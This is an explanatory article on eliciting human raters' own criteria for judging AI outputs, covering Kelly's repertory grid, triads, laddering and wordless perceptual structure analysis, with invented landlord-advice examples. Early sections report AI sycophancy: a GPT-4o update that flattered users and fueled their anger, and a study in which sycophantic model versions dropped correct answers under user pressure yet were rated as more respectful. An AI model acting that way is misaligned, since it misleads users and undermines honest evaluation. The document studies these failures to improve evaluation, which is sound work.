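# Eliciting People's Own Criteria for Judging AI Outputs

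## Criteria chosen by designers and criteria drawn from raters

Developers train and test AI systems such as chatbots on human judgments. People compare or score a system's answers on qualities like "helpful" and "harmless", usually picked by the developers, who then adjust the system toward the answers that do well. In criteria elicitation, the criteria come from raters, the people who judge the outputs. They may be paid annotators, experts or ordinary users. An interviewer shows a rater several outputs, asks how they differ and writes down the distinctions the rater draws. The main procedures are the repertory grid, triadic comparison and laddering. The repertory grid comes from the American psychologist George Kelly, who published his theory in 1955. Psychologists, market researchers, food scientists and audio engineers have since used methods of this kind, mostly on things other than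 AI outputs.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the scoring criteria that a language model wrote for one user's request. The user asked a chatbot to list and analyze the investment strategies and history of every company on the NASDAQ, a stock exchange with thousands of listings. The most heavily weighted criteria are listing every company, describing each one's strategy and analyzing each one's history. An answer that goes company by company, starting with Apple and Amazon, passes even though it doesn't mention that a single reply can't cover them all. A person about to invest money would presumably want to know this, but no criterion covers it, so leaving it out doesn't affect the score.

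Fu and colleagues call such gaps dimensional blind spots. When they had the model write criteria again while playing five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist), the criterion with the highest weight in the new list was admitting that the request was too broad. Because a model played the roles, the example doesn't show what actual users would have named.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's evaluations generally looked good before release, and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy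 and relied on the favorable results. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

An elicitation interview starts from remarks like that one. The interviewer would put the new model's answers beside the old model's and ask how they differed. Some of the testers had already mentioned "tone and style", which is close to sycophancy but not the same thing. More questions might or might not have led them to identify sycophancy.

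### How human judgments reach a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters rank a model's outputs according to some criterion. Second, if several people judged the same output, the developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority vote. Third, they use the resulting preference data to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs in place of a human. Fourth, they adjust the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

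The arithmetic of the reward model is worth a look because of what it leaves out. In the standard method, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe, the reward model gives each answer a score r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores so as to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. All that enters about the rater is which answer won. Someone who chose A because it admitted doubt and someone who chose A because it was shorter leave identical records. And people do differ in this way: as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, one user may prefer a detailed answer that another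 finds too verbose.

A rubric, which is a list of explicit and often weighted criteria for scoring an output, keeps more of the reasons for a judgment. Increasingly, a language model acts as the judge. It decides whether the output passes each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of passes. Developers use these scores to compare systems or directly as the reward in training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes methods in which a language model replaces the human rater and supplies the preference labels.

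Designers choose criteria throughout this process. They select the raters, word the question, and make other decisions that look merely technical. Coyne mentions checking raters against "gold" answers that the designers wrote, which builds in the designers' criteria a second time, and averaging out disagreement, which can erase what a minority of raters cared about. Designers also decide how much each signal counts. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

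The choice is more visible with rubrics. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, survey the field and find rubrics written by experts, by language models, and by the two together. They include a category for "implicit-expectation" criteria, which users expect an answer to meet but never state, so rubric designers know about this gap. Designers still shape the criteria when a model writes them. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reproduces a prompt that instructs the model to write criteria with clear pass/fail boundaries, avoid vague words such as "good" and prefer objective checks. These instructions are sensible, but they would also exclude "felt slightly off" before anyone had found out what it meant.

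Whether this is a problem depends on what the raters are for, and Coyne helps distinguish the cases. Sometimes a developer wants raters to extend its own judgment to more cases than it has time for. The developer should then provide the criteria, and raters' private ones get in the way. But a developer may instead want evidence about what a community thinks, or may treat a representative group of raters as having some authority over how the system behaves. In both cases, fixing the dimensions in advance decides part of the question before the raters can give their views. Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each dimension. This seems right, since a company can reasonably impose its own rule about weapons instructions while asking the public what counts as condescending.

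### Kelly's personal constructs

Kelly came to a similar problem through clinical work. Gaines and Shaw recount in *Personal Construct Psychology and the Cognitive Revolution* that he ran traveling psychology clinics from a college in Kansas from 1931 to 1943. He did some of this work in public schools, where teachers described the problems they saw in their pupils. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kelly, George Alexander*, he concluded that these descriptions often reflected the teacher more than the pupil.

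Personal construct theory, which he published in 1955, starts from the claim that people are always trying to anticipate what will happen next. They notice that something recurs and mark it with a contrast, such as trusting versus suspicious people. Kelly called such a contrast a construct, and it works as a small hypothesis. If I take a colleague to be trusting, I expect certain things of that colleague, and I may have to revise the construct when they don't happen. Kelly thought that ordinary people form and revise hypotheses as scientists do, and that psychologists had no privileged set of terms for describing people.

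The two-sidedness matters because the meaning of one side depends on the other. Bourne and Jankowicz (2024), in *George Kelly's Legacy*, point out that "good" as opposed to "inadequate" means something very different from "good" as opposed to "evil". The opposite also has to be a plausible alternative. Fransella (2016), in *What Is a Personal Construct?*, observes that it makes more sense to say "that is not a door" about a window than about a leaf.

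Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" on a rating form may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Testing the raters twice won't reveal this, because each can be consistent about a different thing. Asking each of them for the opposite of "helpful" probably would, because answers such as "vague", "cold" and "all theory" are easy to tell apart.

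A psychologist who hands out a questionnaire learns where people stand on dimensions the psychologist chose. Bourne and Jankowicz quote Kelly's alternative: "If you want to know what a person thinks why not ask him?" But people can't always answer. Fransella stresses that some constructs have no words attached, as when someone dislikes a stranger well before working out why. Kelly therefore asked respondents to compare people they knew. In his Role Construct Repertory Test, a person names real people who fit a list of roles. The textbook chapter *Kelly* reprints the list, which includes a teacher you disliked and an employer you found hard to get along with. The interviewer then picks three of these people and asks how two are alike and different from the third. The George Kelly Society's *Repertory Grid Methods* gives a typical reply: my mother and I are trusting of people, whereas my father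 is always suspicious of their motives.

Most users of the method now add ratings, so the respondent in effect writes a questionnaire and then fills it in. In the George Kelly Society's example, a respondent produces 15 constructs and rates 10 people on each from 1 to 7, giving 150 ratings. On one construct, "mother" gets a 1 for very trusting and "father" a 5 for moderately suspicious.

The vocabulary carries over to AI fairly easily. An *element* is one of the things a person compares, here usually one AI output. Elements have to be of the same kind, and The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Element selection* warns that they determine which constructs will appear. For example, a rater who sees only answers about tax law is unlikely to mention warmth. A *construct* is a dimension the person uses to tell elements apart, and its two ends are its *poles*, as in "admits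 doubt" against "sounds certain". A *triad* is a set of three elements shown together so that the person can say how two are alike and differ from the third. *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique* (2009) points out that three elements yield only one triad, so an interviewer needs at least four to ask more than once. A *repertory grid* is the table of one person's ratings of every element on every construct.

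*Laddering* moves from a construct to the reason it matters. The interviewer asks which pole the person prefers and why, turns the reason into a new construct with two poles, and repeats. The resulting chain of constructs is the *ladder*. In Bourne and Jankowicz's example, a manager starts with "innovative" against "risk-averse", moves up through openness to the future and confronting change, and ends at "happily self-confident" against "fearful and anxious about life". Asking "in what way, specifically?" leads down the ladder instead, toward things an observer could check. In an invented example about an AI answer, a ladder might go up from "admits doubt" to "I can decide what to verify", and down to "says which figures are estimates".

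Gaines and Shaw describe how the repertory grid was used to draw out specialists' knowledge for expert systems, an earlier kind of AI program built on that knowledge. More recently, *Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction* (2019) used the grid to study how people perceive voice assistants, which is about as close as the older literature comes to judging chatbot answers.

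### The case for asking, and the case for telling

The argument for eliciting people's own criteria is that criteria supplied by researchers can be irrelevant without anyone noticing. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes. On rating scales that the researchers supplied, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious and 78% as empathetic. When an open question asked what had made them feel they were or weren't talking to a human, 32.1% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24.4% the chatbot's grasp of their perspective and 22.5% its speed. Empathy came up in 5.5% of replies, and consciousness in fewer than 0.5%.

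This doesn't make the 75% wrong, since a person can believe a chatbot is conscious and not think of it when asked an open question, and people rarely list everything that influenced them. But it does suggest that a rating shows only that someone was able to answer, not that the dimension mattered to them. People answering the open question also mentioned response speed, which theory-driven scales had tended to leave out. Because it was a plain survey question without triads or ladders, the result supports asking people in general more than it supports Kelly's way of asking.

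Users' varied preferences are another reason to draw criteria from raters. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that a single default can't capture every preference among its then 500 million weekly users. A single list of criteria presumably can't either.

Provided criteria, however, make it possible to compare groups. If every rater uses different dimensions, nobody can say that one group liked a model better than another did. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* strongly favors elicitation for understanding an individual, but allows that provided constructs may suit studies of patterns across large groups. Provided criteria also take less work, because a designer writes the list once, whereas an interviewer has to sit down with each person.

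The strongest argument for criteria chosen by designers is that raters can't see some harms. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model several sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first stayed correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic one. Nearly 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy or get feedback on an email. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. None of them had seen the accuracy test, and someone chatting about the four-day week has little chance of discovering that the assistant would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Interviews about respect and satisfaction might have accurately explained why these people preferred the less reliable assistant.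 Someone has to include accuracy among the criteria whether or not raters mention it.

For group studies, the *Manual* recommends a middle course of eliciting constructs freely from a pilot sample, picking the most representative, and giving those to everyone. A developer could add its own criteria for accuracy and safety to the list. A shared list loses some individual detail, but it's probably the most realistic way to get elicited criteria into a training pipeline.

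### What the evidence has to settle

All of this assumes that raters already have criteria to elicit, and Ghafouri and colleagues give reason to doubt that. People often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. In their analysis of two sets of preference data, dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If ratings are that fragile, constructs might be too, and a rater who says "admits doubt" on Monday might say "long-winded" on Friday. Kelly expected constructs to change with experience. Criteria drift, in which raters' standards change as they see and grade more outputs, is a version of this.

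A stable construct may still not affect a rater's choices, because people can sincerely name a quality and then choose against it. Naveed and Fain's own result is in tension with an international survey they cite, in which truthfulness was the value people mentioned most often when asked what they expected of AI. So researchers need to check whether the constructs a rater names predict the rater's choices.

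Interviews take time, so developers need to know whether ten people are enough or they need a thousand, and whether a machine can do the interviewing. They also need to know whether the methods work outside the places where psychologists developed them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the same chatbot as more humanlike than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.98 against 3.29 on a five-point scale). Those ratings were all on one shared dimension, so we can't tell from them whether people in those countries would name different dimensions, or would take to comparing items three at a time.

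Finally, elicited criteria have to improve rewards, and they compete with inexpensive rubrics written by language models. In tests by Fu and colleagues, rubrics from a model playing five roles beat the strongest alternative at predicting preferences by 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points. Models trained with these rubrics as rewards scored 1.7 points higher on a general benchmark and 3.4 points higher on a medical one than models trained with the best single-voice rubric. The method took five language model calls per question and no interviews. If real people name criteria that the simulated roles don't, interviewing them may well be worth the money, but researchers would have to compare the two methods to find out.

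## Choosing outputs to compare and asking how they differ

An elicitation interview has eight steps:

1. Fix the purpose.
2. Choose the raters.
3. Choose six to twelve outputs.
4. Show a rater a triad and ask how the three differ.
5. Write down both poles.
6. Ask whether the same three differ in some other way.
7. Check the wording with the rater.
8. Go on to another triad, and stop when new triads add nothing.

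Small decisions about which outputs to compare and how to ask about their differences change what raters say. Most of what researchers know about these decisions comes from studies in which people compared acquaintances, teaching activities or diagrams. Applying it to AI answers is an extrapolation, though mostly a plausible one.

### Purpose, raters and outputs

The purpose has to be narrow enough that the rater keeps judging the same thing. In *The Repertory Grid*, a long critique of the method, Yorke (1983) remarks that as a new teacher he would have described science teaching one way in the safety of the staffroom and another way when he was about to lose control of a class. A rater who hears only "compare these answers" can likewise judge one triad as legal advice and the next as prose. It helps to put the purpose into the question. EduTech Wiki's *Repertory grid technique* gives the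 example of asking what sets two people apart from a third "in the way they go about their job". For a chatbot, the phrase might be "as advice you would act on".

EduTech Wiki also recommends respondents who have practical experience of the subject. Yorke saw why when he took part in someone else's grid study, which mixed teachers he knew with strangers shown in short video clips. He noticed that he was sorting the strangers by physical appearance and teaching style, although he had plenty of ideas about teaching. Raters with no stake in a question will probably judge AI answers in a similar way, by length and bullet points. For a question about rental deposits, it makes sense to interview people who rent. A housing lawyer would notice other things, such as a wrong deadline, so the developer has to decide whose criteria it wants.

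The choice of outputs is the strictest limit on which criteria people can mention. Triads bring out differences, so a quality that all the outputs share can't appear. Baum (2020), in *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics with the Repertory Grid Technique*, points out that if every diagram is black, nobody will mention color. Similarly, if all six answers hedge, nobody is likely to mention hedging, however much it irritates them. Yet a habit that a model shows every time may be exactly what its developer needs to hear about. Someone who compared the flattering GPT-4o's answers only with one another could easily have missed the flattery.

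Outputs that vary too much are also hard to compare. Yorke describes a study in which student teachers listed whatever came to mind about teaching, including chalk, the headmaster and worry. Some of them found such a mixture hard to compare, and the constructs they produced were often few and very general. A poem, a recipe and a tax answer would cause the same problem, because the most obvious difference is what kind of text each one is. Comparing several answers to one prompt is safer, but the researcher then has to repeat the interview with other prompts before generalizing.

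The answers can come from one model, from several, or from a researcher who edits them. Answers from one model are closest to what raters see in training, but they share that model's habits. Using several models exposes those habits, but one company's formatting or stock greeting may keep raters from noticing other differences. Yorke cites an experiment by Canter and colleagues in which a photograph's background influenced how people rated the person in it. A neat layout could plausibly have a similar influence on how people rate bad advice.

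Editing an answer guarantees variation on a chosen point. For example, a researcher can delete every expression of doubt and leave the rest alone. But because the researcher chose the dimension, a rater who mentions it shows only that they noticed the difference. A mixture of all three sources seems best, with some answers that are clearly good and some that are clearly poor. Yorke concedes that researchers usually cannot draw a truly random sample of elements because they cannot define the full population. They can only make a reasoned case for the set they choose.

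Here is an invented set that follows this advice. The user asked, "My landlord is keeping my deposit. What can I do?"

| Answer | Where it comes from | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| A | Chatbot 1 | Starts with one step: write to the landlord today and ask for an itemized list of deductions. Adds that the deadline depends on where the user lives, which it doesn't know. |
| B | Chatbot 1, second attempt | Eleven options in no particular order, from a phone call to a lawsuit. Gives a 30-day deadline as if it applied everywhere. |
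| C | Chatbot 2 | Starts by explaining what a deposit is and urging the user to stay calm. Then says to reread the lease first and write to the landlord second. Gives the 30-day deadline. |
| D | Chatbot 2, second attempt | Nine options, with reminders to be polite and to read things before signing them. Says it doesn't know the local rules. |
| E | Edited copy of B | The same eleven options, but says that deadlines vary and that it can't tell which one applies. |
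| F | Edited copy of A | The same first step, but gives the 30-day deadline with no sign of doubt. |

### Wording the question

The second half of Kelly's question, about how the third item differs, causes trouble because the difference a person names may have nothing to do with how the other two are alike. Yorke reports some odd constructs that Resnick and Landfield collected in 1961, such as "clever" against "anti-social". With AI answers, a rater might say that two "say what to do first" and the third "sounds certain". Those are probably halves of two different constructs, so the rater will struggle to score every answer later on a scale from one to the other.

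The alternative is to ask, "What is the opposite of that?" Epting and colleagues compared the two wordings in a 1971 experiment that Yorke summarizes. They drew twelve constructs from each of 43 female undergraduates. Twenty gave opposites, and the other 23 said how the third item differed. Five days later, each student got her 24 poles back as separate labels and sorted the same list of 22 elements under each label. If two poles are real opposites, the elements under one shouldn't appear under the other. Of the constructs from the "opposite" wording, 73% met the researchers' criterion, compared with 57% from the "difference" wording.

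So asking for opposites gives cleaner scales, although more than a quarter still failed. But the second pole tends to be more unflattering, and a person's constructs tend to resemble one another more. Yorke adds that the logical opposite may not be the contrast a person uses in life. Someone who has worked with ruthless colleagues may contrast "ambitious" with "does not trample on colleagues", which "unambitious" would not capture.

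A sensible compromise is to ask the rater how the third answer differs, which keeps their attention on an actual answer, and then ask whether that difference is the opposite of what the other two share. If it isn't, the interviewer asks for the opposite of the similarity and the opposite of the difference, which may produce two constructs.

Whichever wording the interviewer uses, the rater has to supply the second pole, because the opposite that seems obvious to the interviewer may not be the one the rater has in mind. Yorke recounts that when Carter and colleagues asked 135 teachers for the opposite of "kind", 40 said "unkind", 39 said "mean", 28 said "cruel" and 28 gave other answers. Raters also often just put "not" in front of the first pole. Yorke later suspected that he had accepted this too readily and that pressing a little more would have produced better contrasts.

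Some people find triads hard because they can see a difference between two items but can't first say how a pair is alike. An interviewer can show them two outputs at a time instead. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* demonstrates comparison in pairs with a client called Daniel, who was asked whether he and his mother were more similar or more different. He said they were similar because both were anxious, and gave "relaxed" as the opposite. He said his mother and father were different because his father tended to be irresponsible and his mother was more committed. After nine pairs, Daniel had no more constructs to offer.

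Pairs are also easier to remember. Yorke cites a study of tastes in which people couldn't keep three flavors in mind, and three long AI answers may be nearly as hard to remember. But triads seem to produce more varied constructs, and Yorke thinks pairs tend to produce dictionary opposites. For AI outputs, it seems reasonable to start with triads and switch to pairs if the rater gets stuck or the answers run to several pages.

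A third way is to lay out all the outputs and have the rater sort them into piles. Yorke expects this to give broad, bland constructs, because each one has to apply to every output. Asking people to list what matters to them, with nothing to compare, takes even less effort but can miss a lot. In a study by Kerry that Yorke describes, primary teachers who named the important factors in how a classroom functions tended to leave out pupils' reading competence, but generally marked it as important when they saw it on a checklist.

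Adding an imagined item to a triad gets around the limits of the sample, at least partly. The George Kelly Society includes "one's ideal self" among the people a respondent compares, and Baum suggests placeholders such as an "ideal visualization" or a "worst visualization". An interviewer could ask a rater to compare two real answers with the best answer they can imagine. If every real answer hedges and the rater hates hedging, the imagined answer won't hedge, so the comparison can reveal that criterion.

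The ideal answer shouldn't be in every triad, because an element that is always present can restrict new constructs to whatever the other two suggest. Yorke, following work by Bender, makes this point about the self as an element. He also speculates that people judge vague elements by how things ought to be and specific ones by how they are. For example, a rater may want the ideal answer to cite sources but never look for them in real answers. One or two triads with the ideal answer near the end are probably enough, and the interviewer should mark the constructs that come from them.

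### When one difference hides another

In most triads, one difference stands out, and it can hide a lesser one. This is called construct masking. For example, if one answer is three times as long as the others, the rater may mention the length, and the interviewer may move on without learning that it was also the only answer to express uncertainty. Masking matters for AI outputs because developers often already know how to measure the obvious differences, such as length and layout.

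The remedy is to ask again before changing the triad. UXmatters' *The Repertory Grid* (2007) has participants change which two of the three examples they treat as alike. This works because a construct that divides three outputs must put two on one side and one on the other, and there are only three ways to do that. The interviewer can ask what outputs A and B share that C lacks, then what A and C share that B lacks, and then what B and C share that A lacks.

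Asking again fails when two differences divide the triad in the same way. Suppose A and C are both short and both say what to do first, while B is long and doesn't. A rater who mentions length has already paired A with C, and may not mention the other difference. The interviewer then needs a different triad, with a long answer that does say what to do first. Yorke found that his teachers got stuck on some triads, and that a completely new one was often enough to get them going again.

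If the interviewer presses too hard, a polite rater may invent a difference to please them. Yorke treats the remark "I hadn't thought of it that way before" as a warning. It may mean that the person is applying a familiar idea to these things for the first time. If so, the idea may have played no part in their earlier judgments. Such a construct can still be useful, but the interviewer should note how much prompting it took.

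The choice of triads matters too, because the particular combination of items on the table has a marked effect on what people say. Six outputs can form 20 different triads and twelve can form 220, so nobody goes through them all for a large set. Picking at random removes the researcher's bias but may show one output seven times and another twice. Yorke prefers a balanced schedule. For six answers, ten triads are enough to show each answer five times and bring each pair together twice:

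ABC, BDE, AEF, CDF, ABF, ACD, BCE, ADE, BDF, CEF

In this order, neighboring triads never share more than one answer. Bender tested the effect of repetition with 60 junior social workers and found that triads sharing two elements with the previous triad tended to yield less important constructs. Yorke isn't very impressed by this result because the effect was modest and Bender inferred importance from a statistical analysis of the ratings. Still, changing the order takes no extra effort.

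### Checking the words and knowing when to stop

One of Yorke's teachers said that two activities "encourage interest" and gave "drollness" as the contrast. Yorke took this to mean dry humor, but when he asked, he learned that she meant making science seem like a lot of mechanical exercises. He could see that "drollness" was strange, but he worried more about ordinary words that nobody checks. AI evaluation uses many such words, including "clear", "natural" and "helpful", which seem to need no explanation.

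Fransella, Bell and Bannister (2004), in *A Manual for Repertory Grid Technique*, distinguish a construct, which is a discrimination, from its verbal label. The interviewer can therefore check their understanding of a construct by reading back both poles and asking the rater where an answer from outside the triad belongs. If the rater puts it somewhere surprising, the interviewer has misunderstood the label. If the rater can't place it, the construct may not apply to the whole set. For example, "quotes the right law" against "quotes the wrong law" doesn't apply to an answer that quotes no law.

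*A Manual for the Repertory Grid* advises dropping constructs that don't serve the study, such as similar hair color in a clinical interview. With AI outputs, it's better to drop constructs only after all the interviews are over. A rater who says "uses exclamation marks" may be noticing condescension, and a researcher who deletes that construct during the interview because it looks trivial is bringing designers' criteria back into the study.

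Baum recommends ending the interview when three triads in a row produce no new construct. He didn't let participants see their earlier replies because he thought they would avoid repeating themselves and look for synonyms instead. Repetition is useful because it shows that the rater is running out of constructs. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* lists repetition, fatigue and superficial replies as signs to stop, and sets a maximum of about twenty constructs.

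Baum's results suggest that this rule works reasonably well for a group. He interviewed 30 economics students in three groups of ten, and gave each group 12 randomly generated diagrams of dots joined by lines. Earlier experiments had shown that 13 properties of these diagrams, such as the number of crossing lines, affect how easily people read them. Every group came up with all 13. The students also distinguished diagrams by the size and uniformity of the empty areas between lines, which Baum hadn't found in the published lists. The match depends partly on how he translated the students' words into measurable properties. On average, about half the participants used any given property, so one person's list is much less complete than ten people's.

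For a single rater, stopping after three empty triads may be too early. Yorke checked 27 grids from his science teachers to see when each teacher's most important construct had appeared. It came in the first third of the interview 8 times, in the middle third 12 times and in the last third 16 times (some grids had ties). The sample is small, but it counts against stopping early to save time.

A rater with no more to add has only run out of things to say about these outputs in this setting. New teachers worry a lot about controlling a class, yet only two of Yorke's 27 grids contained a construct about discipline. He thinks one of those two arose because a colleague's class was noisy next door. When he interviewed the same teacher again at the end of the year, in a quiet room, discipline didn't come up, even though the teacher had just sent a pupil for punishment and later admitted to serious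 discipline problems.

### The landlord interview

In the invented example, the interviewer gives the six answers to a renter who has lost a deposit before. The interviewer asks her to read them as advice she would act on.

The first triad is A, B and C. She groups A and C because each "says what to do first", whereas B "lists everything". The interviewer asks whether listing everything is the opposite of saying what to do first. She says it is, and that when she gets a list of eleven things, she does none of them. This gives the construct "says what to do first / lists everything".

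Before changing the triad, the interviewer asks whether any other two outputs belong together. The participant pairs A and B because they "talk normally", while C is "patronizing". "Normally" could mean almost anything, so the interviewer asks what she means. She says C explains what a deposit is, as if she were twelve, and settles on "talks to me as an adult / talks down to me". The interviewer would have missed this difference without asking for a second pairing. She doesn't mention a third difference, which is that only A includes a disclaimer about not knowing the local deadline.

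The next triad is B, D and E. All three are long lists, so her first construct can't separate them. She says D is condescending, which she has said before, so the interviewer asks again. B and E are nearly identical, but this time she notices the altered sentence. D and E each include an admission that the AI doesn't know something, and B does not. Her new construct is "admits what it does not know / sounds certain throughout".

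The researcher partly planted this construct by editing B into E, which made the difference easier to see. But A and D already differed from B and C in the same way before the edit, and when the interviewer puts the first triad back on the table, the participant immediately sorts A as "admits" and B and C as "sounds certain".

The triads AEF, CDF and ABF produce no new constructs. She calls B "a wall of text", but the interviewer checks and finds that this means the same as "lists everything". By Baum's rule the interview could end here, after five triads. Only five remain on the schedule, so the interviewer runs them too and hears the same three constructs.

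No set of comparisons among these six answers would have revealed that they all take her side. None of them includes a question about whether she damaged the apartment or still owes rent, though that could decide whether she gets her money back. A triad that includes an imagined ideal answer might reveal this omission, but only if she already wants an adviser to ask about those things. A more reliable way is to add a seventh answer that opens with the question and see whether she finds it useful or insulting.

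## Comparing outputs in threes without naming the difference

The renter in the landlord interview found words for all three of her constructs, but a rater may notice a difference and have no words for it, so the interviewer can't write it down. A rater may also call an answer "warm" because people say that about chatbots, without having noticed any warmth. Choisel and Wickelmaier (2006) raise both problems for listening tests in *Extraction of Auditory Features and Elicitation of Attributes*. They point out that when a listener calls a recording "enveloping", researchers can only assume that the listener felt surrounded by the sound.

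It's also hard to compare one person's words with another's. Members of listening panels tend to choose different words, and according to Aalborg University's project page *Formal concept analysis*, it's unclear whether they hear different things or just label the same things differently. The same doubt arises if one rater calls an answer "robotic" and another calls it "stiff".

In two methods, people name the features or dimensions behind their judgments only at the end, if at all. Perceptual structure analysis works out the features one person uses from a long series of yes-or-no answers. Odd-one-out embedding estimates the dimensions a group uses from many choices of which item doesn't belong.

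### Perceptual structure analysis

The rater first looks through all the items for features. Choisel and Wickelmaier's listeners practiced on drawings, using a tutorial reprinted in Wickelmaier's *Indirect scaling methods applied to the identification and quantification of auditory attributes* (2005). The drawings are big or small shapes with solid or dashed outlines. The listener looks at three of them and says whether the first two share a feature that the third lacks, without having to name the feature. The answer is yes if only the first two are triangles, and no if all three are dashed and have nothing else in common.

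The rater then answers the same question about the real items, with every pair set against every other item. For n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair faces n − 2 others, so the number of questions is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2

Each triad contains three pairs, so the number of questions is three times the number of triads. Four items need 12 questions, seven need 105 and twelve need 660.

Next, the researcher tests the answers for transitivity. Suppose a rater says that a and b share nothing that c lacks. Then c has every feature that a and b have in common. If the rater also says that b and c share nothing that d lacks, d must have those features too. So the rater contradicts herself if she then says that a and b share something that d lacks.

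Four of the landlord answers are enough to show the whole procedure. A and F say what to do first, while B and E list everything. A and E admit doubt, while B and F sound certain. Here are the renter's 12 replies, with her unspoken reasons in the last column:

| Pair | Do they share a feature this answer lacks? | What she has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| A and F | B: yes. E: yes. | Both say what to do first |
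| B and E | A: yes. F: yes. | Both list everything |
| A and E | B: yes. F: yes. | Both admit doubt |
| B and F | A: yes. E: yes. | Both sound certain |
| A and B | E: no. F: no. | Nothing in particular |
| E and F | A: no. B: no. | Nothing in particular |

To find the features, the researcher takes each pair and adds any answer for which she said no. A and F gain nothing, so {A, F} is a feature. A and B gain E and F, which means they share only what all four answers have. This leaves four features: {A, F}, {B, E}, {A, E} and {B, F}. The researcher draws them as a lattice, a diagram with the four answers along the bottom and a node above for each feature. Lines run from each node to the answers that have the feature, and a single node at the top stands for whatever all four share.

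At this point the researcher knows how the participant groups the answers but not why. So the researcher marks A and E and asks what they have in common that the others don't. The participant might say that in both, the AI admits when it doesn't know something. If she can't put the similarity into words, {A, E} is still a distinction she makes.

Now suppose she makes one mistake. Comparing A, E and F, she is struck by how short A and F are, and says that A and E share nothing that F lacks. This is construct masking again, but here we can detect it because it contradicts her other answers. If F has everything that A and E share, then E and F share all of it too. She has also said that E and F share nothing that B lacks, so B must have everything that A and E share, yet she said that they share something B lacks.

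Reversing any one of these three replies removes the contradiction. Reversing the slip restores the original features, reversing her reply about A and E against B deletes the feature "admits doubt", and reversing her reply about E and F against B creates a feature that A, E and F share. Choisel and Wickelmaier choose the version that needs the fewest changes and, if there is a tie, the one with the most features. They suggest using the labeling session to settle doubtful cases. That would probably work here, since she is unlikely to have an answer when the researcher asks what A, E and F have in common.

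A rater who says yes to everything passes the test, because a contradiction requires some "no" replies. The method also can't separate features that always occur together. A and F are both short and both say what to do first, so {A, F} could stand for either feature or both. As in the verbal interview, the remedy is to use a different set of answers.

### The test on recorded music

Choisel and Wickelmaier compared the wordless method with the repertory grid on reproduced sound. They played excerpts of about five seconds from Beethoven, Rachmaninov, Steely Dan and Sting in eight formats, including mono, stereo and five-channel surround. They matched the formats for loudness so that loudness wouldn't dominate the comparisons. From 78 candidates they selected people who were good at hearing differences in stereo width and at producing words quickly. Thirty-nine of them took part, and all already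 knew the sounds from an earlier experiment.

Ten listeners described differences within triads and ten described differences between pairs. These are the average numbers of descriptors per listener:

| Music | Pairs | Triads |
|---|---|---|
| Beethoven | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Rachmaninov | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Steely Dan | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Sting | 9.9 | 8.2 |

Pairs produced slightly more descriptors overall than triads, even though eight formats make only 28 pairs but 56 triads. Choisel and Wickelmaier suggest that masking is less of a problem with pairs, because there is no third sound to hide a small difference. Pairs also produced cleaner opposites, while the researchers had to rearrange some of the words from triads and check the result with the listener.

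This is weak evidence against starting with triads. Each listener in the triad group heard only two of the four pieces, so each triad average rests on about five people. Nobody urged the listeners to look for a second difference in the same triad. A longer list of descriptors may also just contain more synonyms.

The other 19 listeners used the wordless method on seven formats of one piece each. They answered all 105 questions in each of two sessions of about an hour, then answered again any question on which they had changed their minds. One listener changed 47 of the 105 replies between sessions, close to the number expected from guessing. All 19 gave some contradictory replies. For 11 of them, the researchers found a set of three to eight features that fitted the replies after reversing between 4 and 10 of them. The researchers didn't attempt a fit for the other eight, whose replies were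 too unreliable or contradictory.

So the method failed for about two-fifths of a panel that the researchers had chosen for good hearing and fluent speech. It had worked for most of the 18 listeners in Wickelmaier's earlier experiment with simple synthetic sounds, so the complexity of the music may partly explain the failures. But the eight listeners for whom it failed also had trouble saying what they had based their answers on, and Choisel and Wickelmaier infer that they had never settled on a clear set of features. This is awkward for a method meant to reach what people can't express, because raters who don't have to name a feature still have to pick it out and apply it the same way a hundred times.

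To see whether the methods agreed, the researchers devised categories, sorted everyone's descriptions into them, and ranked the categories by how often they occurred. They did this separately for the features from the wordless method, the individual grid constructs, and the grid constructs after merging those that a listener had used in similar ways. Eight categories were among the top eleven in all three rankings: width, envelopment, elevation, spaciousness, brightness, distance, clarity and naturalness.

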